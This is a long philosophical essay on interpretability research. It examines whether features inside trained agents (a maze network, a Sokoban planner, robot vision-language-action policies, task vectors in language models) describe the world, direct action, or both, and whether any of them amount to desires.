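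With a language model, an experimenter could devalue the cheese by writing that it is poisoned. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) explains that responses to such descriptions are weak evidence because the training text is full of descriptions of how people respond to events, so the model can produce the expected response by continuing the pattern. The paper distinguishes states that come from a description in the input from states that come from the results of the machine's own actions. Devaluing the cheese through the results of the model's own actions would be more convincing, because no text would name the response the experimenter was looking for.

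### Retraining only the later layers

Suppose a researcher freezes the feature and all the weights that produce it, then trains the later layers to avoid the cheese. If those layers learn quickly, the feature must already have held the cheese's location in a usable form, but it need not describe that location. In an agent that always approached the cheese, even a feature that only directed the agent left would indicate that the cheese was on the left, so the later layers could learn to do the opposite. The result would then show only that the information was available, which decoding had already shown.

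The test is more useful for an agent that has learned both tasks. If the two tasks are equally common and the agent's feature specifies the correct move, the feature alone carries no information about which side the cheese is on. Later layers that received the feature without the task cue couldn't learn to report the cheese's side, however long they trained, but they could if the feature marked the cheese. In related evidence, Driscoll and colleagues report that after an initial phase of learning, their recurrent networks could reconfigure existing structures to learn new tasks quickly. This reuse can't by itself show that a structure has a descriptive role, because a network could equally reuse a state that specifies a response.

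The learning speed is hard to interpret without a comparison. Schulz and Scheuber recommend comparing against an identical copy that hasn't had the experience in question, over repeated runs because even identical copies make random choices. When the outcome being measured is learning itself, the copy should also share the training procedure's running statistics and any stored experience. For this test, one could compare how fast later layers learn when they receive the trained feature, a feature from an untrained network, or the cheese's coordinates. If they learn about as fast from the trained feature as from the coordinates, the feature was already close to a plain description of the cheese's location.

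### Does retraining create the separation?

Any experiment that first trains an agent to avoid cheese may create the difference it then finds. Training on both seeking and avoiding cheese can favour a descriptive feature, so a feature that is descriptive after this training may not have been descriptive before it.

Freezing the feature answers only half of this objection, because it preserves the producer but the consumer still changes. Before the retraining, the network had no task cue, so nothing in it could combine the cue with the mark. In the algebra for the corridor, λ had no separate meaning because g never varied. The retrained layers can combine the cue with the mark because the researcher trained them to do so.

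The experiment therefore shows that the feature can serve as a description once other parts of the network have learned to use it that way. This is relevant to whether the agent could easily acquire a new goal, but it doesn't show that the original agent could separate the two roles. By Bauer's standard, a chick doesn't remember where the food was just because we could train it to. The value head is a better place to look in an existing agent, because it has already learned to use the cheese's location.

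### If content depends on history

Teleosemantics raises the other objection. If a feature's content depends on how it acquired its function, tests of what the feature does now can't show what its content consists in. The accidental copy of the maze solver, for example, would give the same test results despite lacking that history.

This isn't a problem for Smith, whose account concerns what states now tend to do, or for Ward, whose criterion concerns what a state could now bring about. A historical theorist can still use the tests as evidence, just as biologists infer what a heart is for from what it does. A trained feature usually has its present effects because similar effects brought reward. The inference is weakest for situations that never arose during training. If an agent has only ever approached cheese, no reward depended on what its feature would do in an avoid task, so the feature's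 effect there may be an accident of the weights.

Researchers can also study the feature's history directly by saving copies of the network during training and running the same tests on each, to find out which effects the feature had while reward was still shaping it. If the agent has a value head, they could use the update rule to calculate how much of each change to the feature came through the value head and how much through the policy. A large contribution from the value head would support a descriptive function, subject to the earlier doubt about whether the value head was reading the cheese's position or the mouse's destination.

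The policy's contribution would be harder to interpret. It depends on how a small change in z alters the probability of a move, and this effect is the same under both decision rules given at the start, as long as the agent always wants cheese. Reward would therefore have shaped the agent in exactly the same way whether the feature was a description or an instruction. On a historical theory, there may then be no fact about which of the two it was. The feature helped the agent both by correctly representing where the cheese was and by bringing the mouse there, and for Millikan those are the two halves of a pushmi-pullyu representation.

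## What do features in other trained agents show?

Researchers have also looked inside agents that plan several moves ahead, choose among targets, or receive a written instruction along with an image. A network trained on these tasks would benefit more than the maze network did from representing where something is separately from what to do about it.

### A plan made of pushes

In Sokoban, the player has to push boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a puzzle impossible to solve. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a recurrent network that had learned the game from reward over two billion steps. They identified 59 of its 96 channels as path channels. Each of the simplest ones stands for one direction, and a high value at a square means that the agent will push a box in that direction from that square.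 Eight other channels mostly mark the target squares, and some also mark the boxes or the agent.

The path channels predict what the agent will do, some for about the next ten moves and others for up to 50. They represent more than the current state of the board. The present positions of the agent, boxes and targets predicted the channels' activations poorly, with correlations below 0.2, but adding the future movements raised the correlation for the box channels to 0.66.

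The channels also affect what the agent does. The researchers edited them to make the agent take a different move, and this worked 86% of the time with the box channels. Erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous move reduced the network's success rate by 58%. Doing this to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41%, compared with 11% for the 37 channels that aren't path channels.

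*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* had used linear probes to read the same future movements from this kind of network. Edits based on probes changed the agent's own steps only 21% of the time, compared with 53% for edits to the channels that mark those steps. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

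The path channels predict and direct the same thing, for example that the box goes right from this square. This makes them more like the intention to spend Friday in Leeds than like the hen's call. On Shea's definition, though, a channel describes the push only if some part of the network relies on the push happening, regardless of what causes it.

The way the network builds its plans suggests this is so. It extends a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Once it has marked a push to the right, it puts the next mark on the square where that push will leave the box. The second push is useful only if the box gets there, so the network seems to use the first mark as information about where the box will be, much as the balancing system uses the command to raise the arm. One could reply that the whole path is a single instruction with several steps,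 and that no step serves as a description when the network adds the next.

The value head may be a clearer case. The agent loses 0.1 in reward with every move, so a longer plan means less future reward, and Taufeeque and colleagues think the value head probably counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, its predictions are accurate only when the agent makes the planned moves. They don't report testing this.

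The mark for a push disappears once the image shows that the agent has made it. This fits both an instruction, which lapses when carried out, and a forecast, which lapses when the push is no longer in the future. Holding the box in place while the agent pushes would be more informative, because an instruction should persist until the push succeeds, whereas a forecast that keeps failing should fade.

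Taufeeque and colleagues also compare the activations to estimates of how good each push would be, the alternative that Butlin raised for the rat's lever press. When two paths are available, the network marks both at first, and the stronger activations then suppress the weaker ones. But their strengths don't follow the reward, so they would be poor estimates of it. The researchers set the network's memory to hold two unfinished paths, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer path, although it would earn less reward. When the longer path was three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one.

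The channels that mark targets are better candidates for pure description. They also stop a path from continuing past the target, so the network uses the target's position for something other than guiding a box towards it. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar path channels. All five networks have the same design, though, and the researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the first network's channels.

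### Which target, and where?

Sokoban's targets are interchangeable, so the network doesn't need to represent one kind of target as more worth pursuing than another. In the maze game Heist, the agent must collect up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, and open the matching locks before it can reach a gem. A researcher trained a smaller variant of the maze network on this game and looked for channels that responded to particular objects.

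The researcher put each key and the gem, one at a time, at the end of the same corridor. The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different levels. As the agent moved, the average activations for the objects rose and fell almost in parallel, with correlations of 0.96 in one layer and 0.93 in another.

This suggested that the level might determine which object the agent pursued. In a four-armed maze with an object in each arm and no locks, the unmodified agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it take the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first 52% of the time. The agent found the green key even though the change was the same at every position and so carried no information about where that key was. The network's choice of target and its record of where the targets are can therefore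 vary separately, although they share the same channels. By the broad definition of a feature used here, they could be two features.

The channels have strongly negative values in the parts of the maze that still contain something to collect. When the agent collects an object, the values around it rise towards zero, and over one episode a channel's average rose from −12.6 to −0.8. Adding a constant to every activation may therefore make the network misrepresent how far the game has progressed, so that the agent acts as though it already had the blue key. If so, the constant changes the agent's target by changing the network's description of the game, and the agent's preferences stay the same. This interpretation doesn't explain why subtracting a constant leads the agent to the red key. Most of the results also come from a single saved copy of one network.

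Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how agents choose targets by looking only at their behaviour. They trained 108 agents in mazes that contained one object at a time, such as a red cross. Twelve agents learned to reach a single object, and the other 96 learned to reach one object and then another. The researchers then gave each agent a choice between two objects, which it had never faced in training, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 mazes for each pair.

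Instead, most of their choices fitted a ranking. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent, and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = σ(s_A − s_B).

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second.

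A consistent ranking might seem to require a state that represents how much each object is worth, separate from any state that represents where it is. But a single feature could produce the same ranking. Suppose the network marks each object's place with a height h that depends on how closely the object resembles the training target, and the agent goes to each place with a probability proportional to e^h. Then

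P(A over B) = e^(h_A) / (e^(h_A) + e^(h_B)) = σ(h_A − h_B),

which is the same formula with heights in place of scores. The position of each mark would indicate where the object is, and its height would settle the choice. Brown and Young didn't examine the networks' internal features, so their results are compatible with either arrangement. Researchers could compare the two by checking whether the heights of such marks match an agent's scores.

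### Agents that receive their goal as an input

Vision-language-action models are robot policies that receive camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the apple". A large network processes both, and a smaller one, called the action expert, turns the result into arm movements. A researcher can change such an agent's task without changing the scene, which wasn't possible with the maze network.

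*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) applies resampling to three of these policies. Suppose the apple is on the left, the banana is on the right, and the robot is asked to pick up the apple. Resampling replaces activations with those from a run in which the layout, the request or both are different. Where the arm goes then depends on what information the replacement activations encode.

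| The other run | If they carry the layout | If they carry the requested object | If they carry the target's location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects swapped, banana requested | Right | Right | Left |
| Same layout, banana requested | Left | Right | Right |
| Objects swapped, apple requested | Right | Left | Right |

With 13 pairs of objects, the researchers found all three kinds of information. In early layers, the activations for the image encoded the layout, and those for the word "apple" or "banana" encoded the requested object. In later layers, the activations for other parts of the text encoded the target's location. The action expert depends mainly on one to three neighbouring layers. When the researchers replaced its input from those layers with input from another run, the arm hardly moved off course if the target was in the same place in both runs, even though the layout and the request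 were different.

The early layers of these policies therefore represent object locations in the same way whatever the goal. The design of MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot guarantees this, because the image comes before the instruction and the image activations can't depend on later input. They are therefore identical under every instruction. The third policy, π0.5, doesn't have this restriction, and the image activations in its middle layers change with the instruction. Copying these activations from one run into another with a different instruction redirects the arm, even when both runs use the same image.

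The early image activations are good candidates for pure description, because the same layout leads to a reach to the left under one request and to the right under another. The target's location is harder to classify. The later activations could mean "the requested object is on the left" or "reach to the left", and in every test the robot had to pick up the object it was asked for. The ambiguity of the cheese channel has returned at a later stage of the computation. To resolve it, researchers could tell the robot to keep its arm away from the apple. (The tests also cover only the first moment of each attempt, and only two possible locations.)

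A network can also represent an object's location correctly and still send the arm elsewhere. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six policies by swapping the requested object with another. Five almost always closed the gripper at the object's old place. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts but usually went to the old place. The researchers also measured attention, which indicates how much the network draws on one part of its input when it processes another. In π0.5, attention from the object's name shifted to the object's new position even though the arm mostly didn't go there.

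The instruction can affect the arm in π0.5 through the image activations, which combine the object's name with what the camera shows, or through a direct route to the action expert. By a stricter count, the unaltered policy reached the moved object 29 times in 200. Cutting the image route reduced this to zero, while cutting the direct route raised it to 64. When the objects were in their usual places, cutting the direct route made almost no difference, and the arm reached the right object in 199 of 200 attempts.

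The route through the image represents where the object is now. The direct route biases the reach towards where the object was during training, either because the name prompts a fixed movement or because the network also represents the object as being in its old place. The mouse's pull towards the top-right corner has the same two possible explanations. Both routes led to the same reach during training, so neither was more successful than the other.

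Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the first route and removed the effect of the second, without retraining the network. In a wider test, this raised the share of attempts that reached a moved object from 22.0% to 52.6%. The change didn't help with barbecue sauce, where attention was little stronger on the right bottle than elsewhere. So a network can fail to reach a moved object either because a description is missing or because another route overrides one that is present.

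### Doing a task and reading about it

Task vectors are a counterpart to these goals in language models. Given the text "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a model will usually continue with "slow". If researchers average the activations at the arrows over many such prompts and add the average to the model's activations on a prompt without examples, the model gives opposites for that prompt too. The vector might be an instruction to give the opposite, or it might describe the text as a list of opposites. If it is a description, we would expect it to occur even when the model reads about opposites without having to produce one.

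Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, broke such vectors down into simpler features in Gemma-1 2B, a small language model. They found some features that prepare the model for a task and others that respond once the text has completed it.

| Features | Share of activation on the arrows | Share of activation on the answers |
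|---|---|---|
| Task execution | 89.8% | 6.5% |
| Task detection | 0.0% | 96.8% |

For most tasks, suppressing the detection features also weakened the matching execution features. This resembles a system in which a description of what the text has been doing helps produce an instruction about what to do next.

But the execution features are also active in ordinary text that sets no task. In the phrase "hot and cold", the feature for opposites is active on "and". The model is reading someone else's sentence, but it is also predicting the next word, so it is doing the task as well. For a network whose output is a prediction of the next word, "an opposite comes next" and "produce an opposite" concern the same word. The feature predicts the writer's next word when the model is reading, and when the model is generating text, its own output makes the prediction true. As with the Sokoban plan,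 a single state both predicts a condition and directs the network to bring it about.

A better test would use text that discusses opposites without calling for one, such as a definition in a grammar book. Two other papers offer indirect evidence. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that effective task vectors in the Qwen3 models tend to be active only at the colon just before an answer is due, so they probably wouldn't be active when a text merely mentions the task. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) finds that vectors from written instructions and vectors from examples depend on different, partly overlapping parts of the model, so the model's state differs somewhat even between two ways of setting the same task.

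### Do more varied goals go with more separate roles?

The number of goals in training doesn't explain how far the roles separate. The Sokoban network has different channels for targets and for pushes even though it had only one goal throughout training, while the Heist network uses the same channels for all four of its kinds of target. It may matter more whether success requires different actions towards the same location. In Sokoban, the right push depends on the walls and the other boxes as well as on the target. In Heist, the objects left in the maze always determine which one comes next, so the network never needs to pursue different goals in the same scene.

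Robot policies allow a more controlled comparison. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested four policies on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks. In LIBERO's Object tasks, each training scene is paired with one requested object, so a policy can infer the task from the scene. In its Goal tasks, the same scene is paired with several tasks, and only the instruction distinguishes them. The researchers replaced the instruction with a random sentence and measured how often each policy still completed the original task.

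| Policy | Object tasks, original instruction | Object tasks, random sentence | Goal tasks, original instruction | Goal tasks, random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 64.9% | 98.0% | 11.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.5% | 52.8% | 97.5% | 4.0% |
| FastWAM | 100.0% | 87.0% | 97.0% | 4.8% |
| LingBot-VA | 99.6% | 49.2% | 97.2% | 12.0% |

All four policies depended far more on the instruction when the scene alone didn't determine the task. In the Object tasks, when asked for a different object in view, they went for it in only 0.5% to 13% of attempts. Yet in the two policies that the researchers tested with a simple probe, it could identify the requested object from the activations almost perfectly. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) reports the same problem in a policy trained to put fruit on a plate. The policy ignored a changed fruit name in all ten attempts,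 and it grasped the right fruit in only 3 of 18 attempts after the researchers moved it. A separate input for the goal is evidently not enough to make a policy follow instructions if the goal never varied independently of the scene during training.

These results concern how much the policies rely on the instruction. They don't show whether a feature for an object's location has become more or less descriptive. The comparison between Sokoban and Heist is even weaker evidence, because the two networks differ in design and the researchers looked for different things in them.

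The closest evidence from inside a network comes from comparing π0.5 before and after further training. Jiang and colleagues found that its activations for the instruction at first grouped mainly by the object named. After further training in which each scene was paired with one task, the middle-layer activations grouped mainly by scene. This is what we would expect if training lets the goal and the scene merge when they always occur together. But the researchers didn't train a second copy on the same scenes with varied requests, so the change could be an effect of further training in general.

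## Does a feature with both roles count as a desire?

Suppose further tests showed that a feature such as channel 55 both describes where the cheese is and directs the mouse there. It would then have something in common with desires, but its directive content alone wouldn't make it a desire, because many directive states aren't desires. Ward, for example, counts a premotor state for grasping as a directive representation, alongside people's intentions and desires, but that state isn't usually considered a desire to grasp something. Shea deliberately leaves beliefs and desires out of his theory, which covers simpler representations.

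The answer affects how we should describe an edit. If the feature is a desire, an experimenter who moves the mark changes what the agent wants. If it isn't, the agent may want the same thing as before but have false information about where it is.

### Can the feature combine with different beliefs?

Someone who wants coffee will go to the kitchen if they think there is some there, and to a café if they think the jar is empty. The desire stays the same while the belief and the action change. This suggests an argument that no double state is a desire:

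1. A desire can combine with different beliefs about how to satisfy it, and so lead to different actions.
2. In a strict pushmi-pullyu representation, the system can't separate the instruction from its description, so the instruction can't combine with a different description.
3. So a strict pushmi-pullyu representation isn't a desire.

Abel and Ho describe this kind of combination for goals. Someone who wants to run the Boston marathon without getting injured will still go for practice runs, but will lengthen them gradually and will start stretching when they learn that it helps prevent injuries. Abel and Ho don't say this is necessary for having a goal, and they distinguish goals from desires, which may not affect behaviour at all. Still, a desire that couldn't combine with anything would be very unlike the ones we attribute to people.

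One of their examples suggests an experiment. A rat may have the goal of reaching a big piece of cheese and a small blue one, or the big piece and a small pink one. Each goal has its own best route. A rat that averaged the two routes might walk straight to the big piece and miss both small ones, whereas a rat that combined the two goals would collect all three. An experimenter could similarly mark two places in a network's feature and see whether the agent visits both by a sensible route. We would learn little if the maze network failed, though, because reaching the cheese always ended the attempt, so the network never had to visit two places.

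The argument's second step is true only of descriptions of where the cheese is. The maze network's later layers do seem to combine the mark with information about the walls, since the same stored marks can contribute to different moves at different squares. But the mark can't combine with a different description of the cheese's location, so it isn't a desire for cheese. When the cheese moves, a person who wants it still wants it and changes their belief about where it is, whereas the network's mark moves.

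The mark might still resemble a desire to go to a particular place, because such desires change with new information. Someone who wants coffee stops wanting to go to the café when they hear it has closed. But they wanted to go because they wanted coffee and believed the café had some. If the mark is like the desire to go to the café, we still have to ask what in the network corresponds to the desire for coffee.

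### Could any state be both a belief and a desire?

Moral philosophers have a more general argument against double states. Followers of David Hume hold that a belief never motivates anyone without a separate desire. On this view, someone who believes the building is on fire runs only because they also want to stay alive. Opponents think some beliefs, especially moral ones, can motivate by themselves. Many appeal to single states that are both belief and desire, known as "besires", a term philosophers attribute to J. E. J. Altham.

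Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, sets out the Humean argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Beliefs and other cognitive states have a mind-to-world direction of fit.
2. Motivational states have a world-to-mind direction of fit.
3. No single state could have both.
4. So no cognitive state is a motivational state.

Most critics reject the claim that no state could have both directions of fit. Smith defended the claim, calling such a state "just plain incoherent". On his dispositional criterion, a besire that p (a single state that is both a belief and a desire that p) would have to both disappear and persist when the person perceived that p was false.

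Margaret Little replied that one state can have two contents, each with its own direction of fit. The hen's call fits this description. If the hen sees that the food is gone, she should stop calling, but if she sees only that the chicks haven't come yet, she should continue. These are different perceptions, so one mechanism can respond to both without incoherence.

Law argues that even a single content can have both directions of fit. He imagines offering someone a vast sum of money to believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall. If they succeed, the evidence gives them a reason to drop the belief and the money gives them a reason to keep it. These are different kinds of reason, so they don't contradict each other. The example shows that two sets of norms can apply to one state, but it doesn't make the belief a desire. The believer has no tendency to make pixies march, and having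 a reason to keep a state doesn't give that state the function of bringing about what it represents.

*A State of Besire* (2021) argues that hope is an actual besire. If Brown hopes for a raise and his boss tells him he won't get one, he will tend to stop believing that he will, but he may go on hoping until he sees his next pay cheque. His hope survives strong evidence, as a desire would, and disappears when the evidence is conclusive, as a belief would.

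Smith also argued that any apparent besire is really a belief and a desire, and that a person could in principle have either without the other. *A State of Besire* responds with the example of Vera and Alex, who both have lottery tickets, want to win, and think winning is possible but unlikely. Alex looks forward to the draw and thinks about what he would buy, while Vera doesn't let herself hope. If they have the same belief and the same desire, hope must involve something more than those two states. A Humean could reply that they differ only in how much they think about winning. Hope is also a poor model for a feature that steers an agent, because Alex's hope doesn't guide him towards winning.

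*Against a Besire Theory of Moral Judgment* argues that the belief and the desire are distinct because a change in the body can end the desire while the belief remains. After a large meal, for example, a person may still believe there is cake in the kitchen but no longer want any. Devaluing the cheese could reveal the same separation in a network. If the agent stopped approaching the cheese but the mark stayed in place, the mark couldn't be the whole of its desire.

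### Why a pushmi-pullyu representation isn't a besire

Sinclair (2012), in *Metaethics, Teleosemantics and the Function of Moral Judgements*, compares besires with Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations. Each is supposed to have both directions of fit, but besires are meant to be states of mature humans who deliberate. The dispute about besires is whether people who can reason from beliefs and desires also have states that motivate them without that reasoning. Millikan proposed her representations for creatures that may not reason this way. A Humean can therefore accept her account of the hen's call and still deny that people have besires. For the same reason, finding a state with both directions of fit in a maze network wouldn't refute the Humean theory of human motivation.

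Smith's argument about separation is also weaker against Millikan's states. We can imagine an animal with only the descriptive half of the hen's call, or only the directive half. Sinclair accepts this but doubts its relevance, because the actual animal can't separate the two in its own thinking while its cognitive mechanisms stay as they are. Bauer's strict condition also concerns the actual organism.

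The line is less clear in some human cases. Millikan tentatively suggests that words such as "rude" describe a thing's power to produce a certain attitude in people and also have the function of producing that attitude in the hearer. Sinclair applies teleosemantics to moral judgements and concludes that their descriptive and directive contents are closely entwined. Such states, if they exist, are much closer to besires than the hen's call is.

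### Is the feature part of a desire?

The author who defended the word "motivation" for channel 55 made the more modest claim that the channel can be part of a motivation. If every motivation is built from parts that aren't motivations, the channel can be one of those parts even if it only marks a position.

This is a good reason to think the channel can be relevant to motivation even though it looks like a map. But being part of a motivation isn't the same as being one. The argument also applies to channels that mark walls, since the mouse couldn't reach the cheese without those channels.

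Ward's requirement of a specific contribution helps to distinguish the cheese channel from the others. Moving the mark changes where the mouse tends to go, while changing the information about walls mainly changes how it gets there. We could then say that the mark specifies the target of a circuit that, as a whole, works somewhat like a desire. I don't think the evidence from the maze network supports calling the mark a desire in any stronger sense.

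Whether the agent as a whole wants cheese depends on the theory of desire. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes narrow dispositionalism, on which a system's desires depend entirely on how it is disposed to behave and think. On this theory, we could establish that the mouse wants cheese without looking inside the network, and no particular channel would have to be the desire. Goldstein and Levinstein say that nearly every theory explains beliefs and desires through some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. When discussing language models, they ask whether a system's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. By that standard, a simple desire for cheese is a poor explanation of the mouse's behavior, because the mouse often passes the cheese on its way to an empty corner.

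### The same mark in a network that avoids cheese

Perhaps the mark only supplies a location, and the desire lies in the later weights, which make the mouse approach whatever location is marked. To test this idea, imagine two networks that are identical up to the layer with the mark. The later layers make the mouse approach the marked location in one network and avoid it in the other.

Suppose the mouse can go left or right. Let D_L and D_R be the lengths of the paths to the mark from the squares on its left and right, and let

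P(left) = σ(w(D_R − D_L)),

where w summarises what the later weights do with the mark. If the left square is two steps nearer the mark, the mouse goes left 88% of the time when w is 1, and 12% of the time when w is −1. When w is 0, it goes left half the time, because the mark has no effect. The mark itself is the same in all three cases. The argument is then:

1. The two networks have the same mark but opposite motivations towards cheese.
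2. A difference in motivation must come from something that differs between them.
3. Only the later weights differ.
4. So the motivation lies in the later weights, and the mark only supplies the location.

A supporter of Millikan would say that the same mark has partly different content in the two networks, because their later layers use it differently. It could mean "there's cheese here, come" in one network and "there's cheese here, keep away" in the other, much as "gift" means a present in English and poison in German. The two networks would show that the mark's directive content depends on the later weights, but they wouldn't show that the mark has no directive content.

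The argument also proves too much, because we can vary the earlier layers in the same way. A third network could have the same later layers as the cheese-seeking network, but earlier layers that mark the maze's exit.

| | Later layers approach the mark | Later layers avoid the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier layers mark cheese | The mouse seeks cheese | The mouse avoids cheese |
| Earlier layers mark the exit | The mouse seeks the exit | The mouse avoids the exit |

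The networks in the left-hand column differ only in their earlier layers, yet one steers the mouse to the cheese and the other steers it to the exit. By the same reasoning, the motivation would lie in the earlier layers. The later weights determine whether the mouse approaches or avoids something, and the earlier ones determine what that thing is. A desire for cheese requires both, so it can't lie in the later weights alone.

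Fixed weights are also probably not the right sort of thing to be a desire. A person can want food before lunch and not afterwards, without any lasting change in their brain's wiring. If an agent learned to approach or avoid cheese depending on a cue, w would vary with the cue, and the activation carrying the cue would be a better candidate for part of a desire than any weight. The agent's motivation could then change while its description of the cheese stayed the same.

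Only an observer who compares the two fixed networks can separate the location from the motivation. Sinclair makes a very similar point about the hen's call. Experimenters could build such a pair by retraining the later layers of one network, but the original might still have no separate desire.

In the standard theory of reinforcement learning, as Abel and Ho explain, a reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each possible experience. They argue that the numbers have meaning only through the preferences they express, so doubling every reward would leave the goal unchanged. But the reward function belongs to the training program, and the trained network doesn't need it to act, which counts against treating the reward as the network's desire. The maze network's pull towards the corner also shows that a network can learn to pursue something its reward function never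 specified.

### Shea's four levels

The question may not have a yes-or-no answer if systems can resemble human believers and desirers to different degrees. Shea lists four kinds of sophistication that go beyond the simplest pushmi-pullyu systems:

- The system has separate representations that purely describe and purely direct.
- It keeps track of whether a directive representation has been satisfied.
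- It can redeploy the vehicle of a description as a directive, or the reverse.
- It can rank its directive representations and decide which to act on.

Systems simpler than a human mind can also redeploy representations. Shea discusses SINBAD, a model by Dan Ryder in which cells learn which conditions go together. If one cell serves as a target, the others settle into values that would bring that target about, so a target of hot water can lead to an instruction to turn the left-hand tap. Similarly, a rat that has repeatedly seen a light paired with food will learn actions that turn the light on, even if no food comes with the light during this learning. Shea thinks this strongly suggests that a representation which described the light has come to direct the rat to produce it.

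He argues that a system can have pure descriptions and pure directives without any of the other three abilities, and he doesn't say which of the four a desire requires. We can still use them as a rough scale of how closely a system resembles a person with beliefs and desires. Each calls for different evidence in a network:

| Ability | Evidence that a network has it |
|---|---|
| Separate descriptions and directives | One edit changes where the agent treats the cheese as being, and another changes whether it approaches or avoids that place |
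| Tracking satisfaction | The agent stops on reaching its target, but carries on if an edit makes it represent the target as unreached |
| Redeploying a vehicle | Activations recorded while the agent only sees an object make it pursue that object when copied into the part that sets its goal |
| Ranking goals | With two goals active, the agent's choice depends on the strength of each and on how likely it is to succeed |

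Nobody has shown that the maze network has any of these abilities. The pulls toward the cheese and the corner could add up in the final layers without the network comparing any goals, even though their competition looks like ranking. There is stronger evidence for separate descriptions and directives in robot policies, because their early layers represent the layout of the scene separately from the requested object. But the activations for the requested object might only describe what the instruction asks for.

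The Sokoban network shows that a feature can meet a higher criterion on the scale without clearly meeting a lower one. Its path marks compete, which looks like ranking, and they disappear after the agent makes the push, which looks like tracking satisfaction. But the marks seem to predict pushes as well as direct them, so they aren't clearly pure directives. They may also be more like intentions than desires, because the stronger path suppresses the weaker one. Sobel and Copp note that people often have conflicting desires without either eliminating the other, whereas a new desire not to visit Paris tends to eliminate an intention to go there.

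### Desires written as text

Language agents seem to come much closer to having humanlike beliefs and desires. These are programs that use a language model to choose actions, and many store observations, plans and goals as text. *AI Wellbeing* argues that a wide range of theories imply that such agents can have beliefs and desires, including Fodor's theory that thinking takes place in an inner language, which for these agents is English.

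An agent that keeps separate lists of observations and goals almost literally has Fodor's belief box and desire box. The sentence "the kitchen is clean" describes the kitchen when it is in the observation list and sets a task when it is in the goal list, and the agent can move it from one list to the other. This separation matters little, however, unless the model treats the lists differently. An experimenter could test this by moving the sentence between the lists and checking whether the agent cleans a dirty kitchen when the sentence is a goal but not when it is an observation.

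On some theories, the agent would still lack desires. *AI Wellbeing* accepts that psychofunctionalists, who define mental states by the roles that psychology discovers, may deny that language agents have desires because these agents work so differently from humans internally. In 2024, Goldstein and Levinstein saw strong evidence that language models themselves have internal representations. They judged the evidence for stable dispositions to act inconclusive, though behaviour in games was suggestive.

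Separate lists also don't imply that the model has separate features. When the agent acts on "the kitchen is clean" as a goal, the model may still use features that both predict the next step and produce it, as the feature for opposites does. The agent's desire would then be a sentence that it can combine with different observations, while the features used to carry it out would still be pushmi-pullyu representations.
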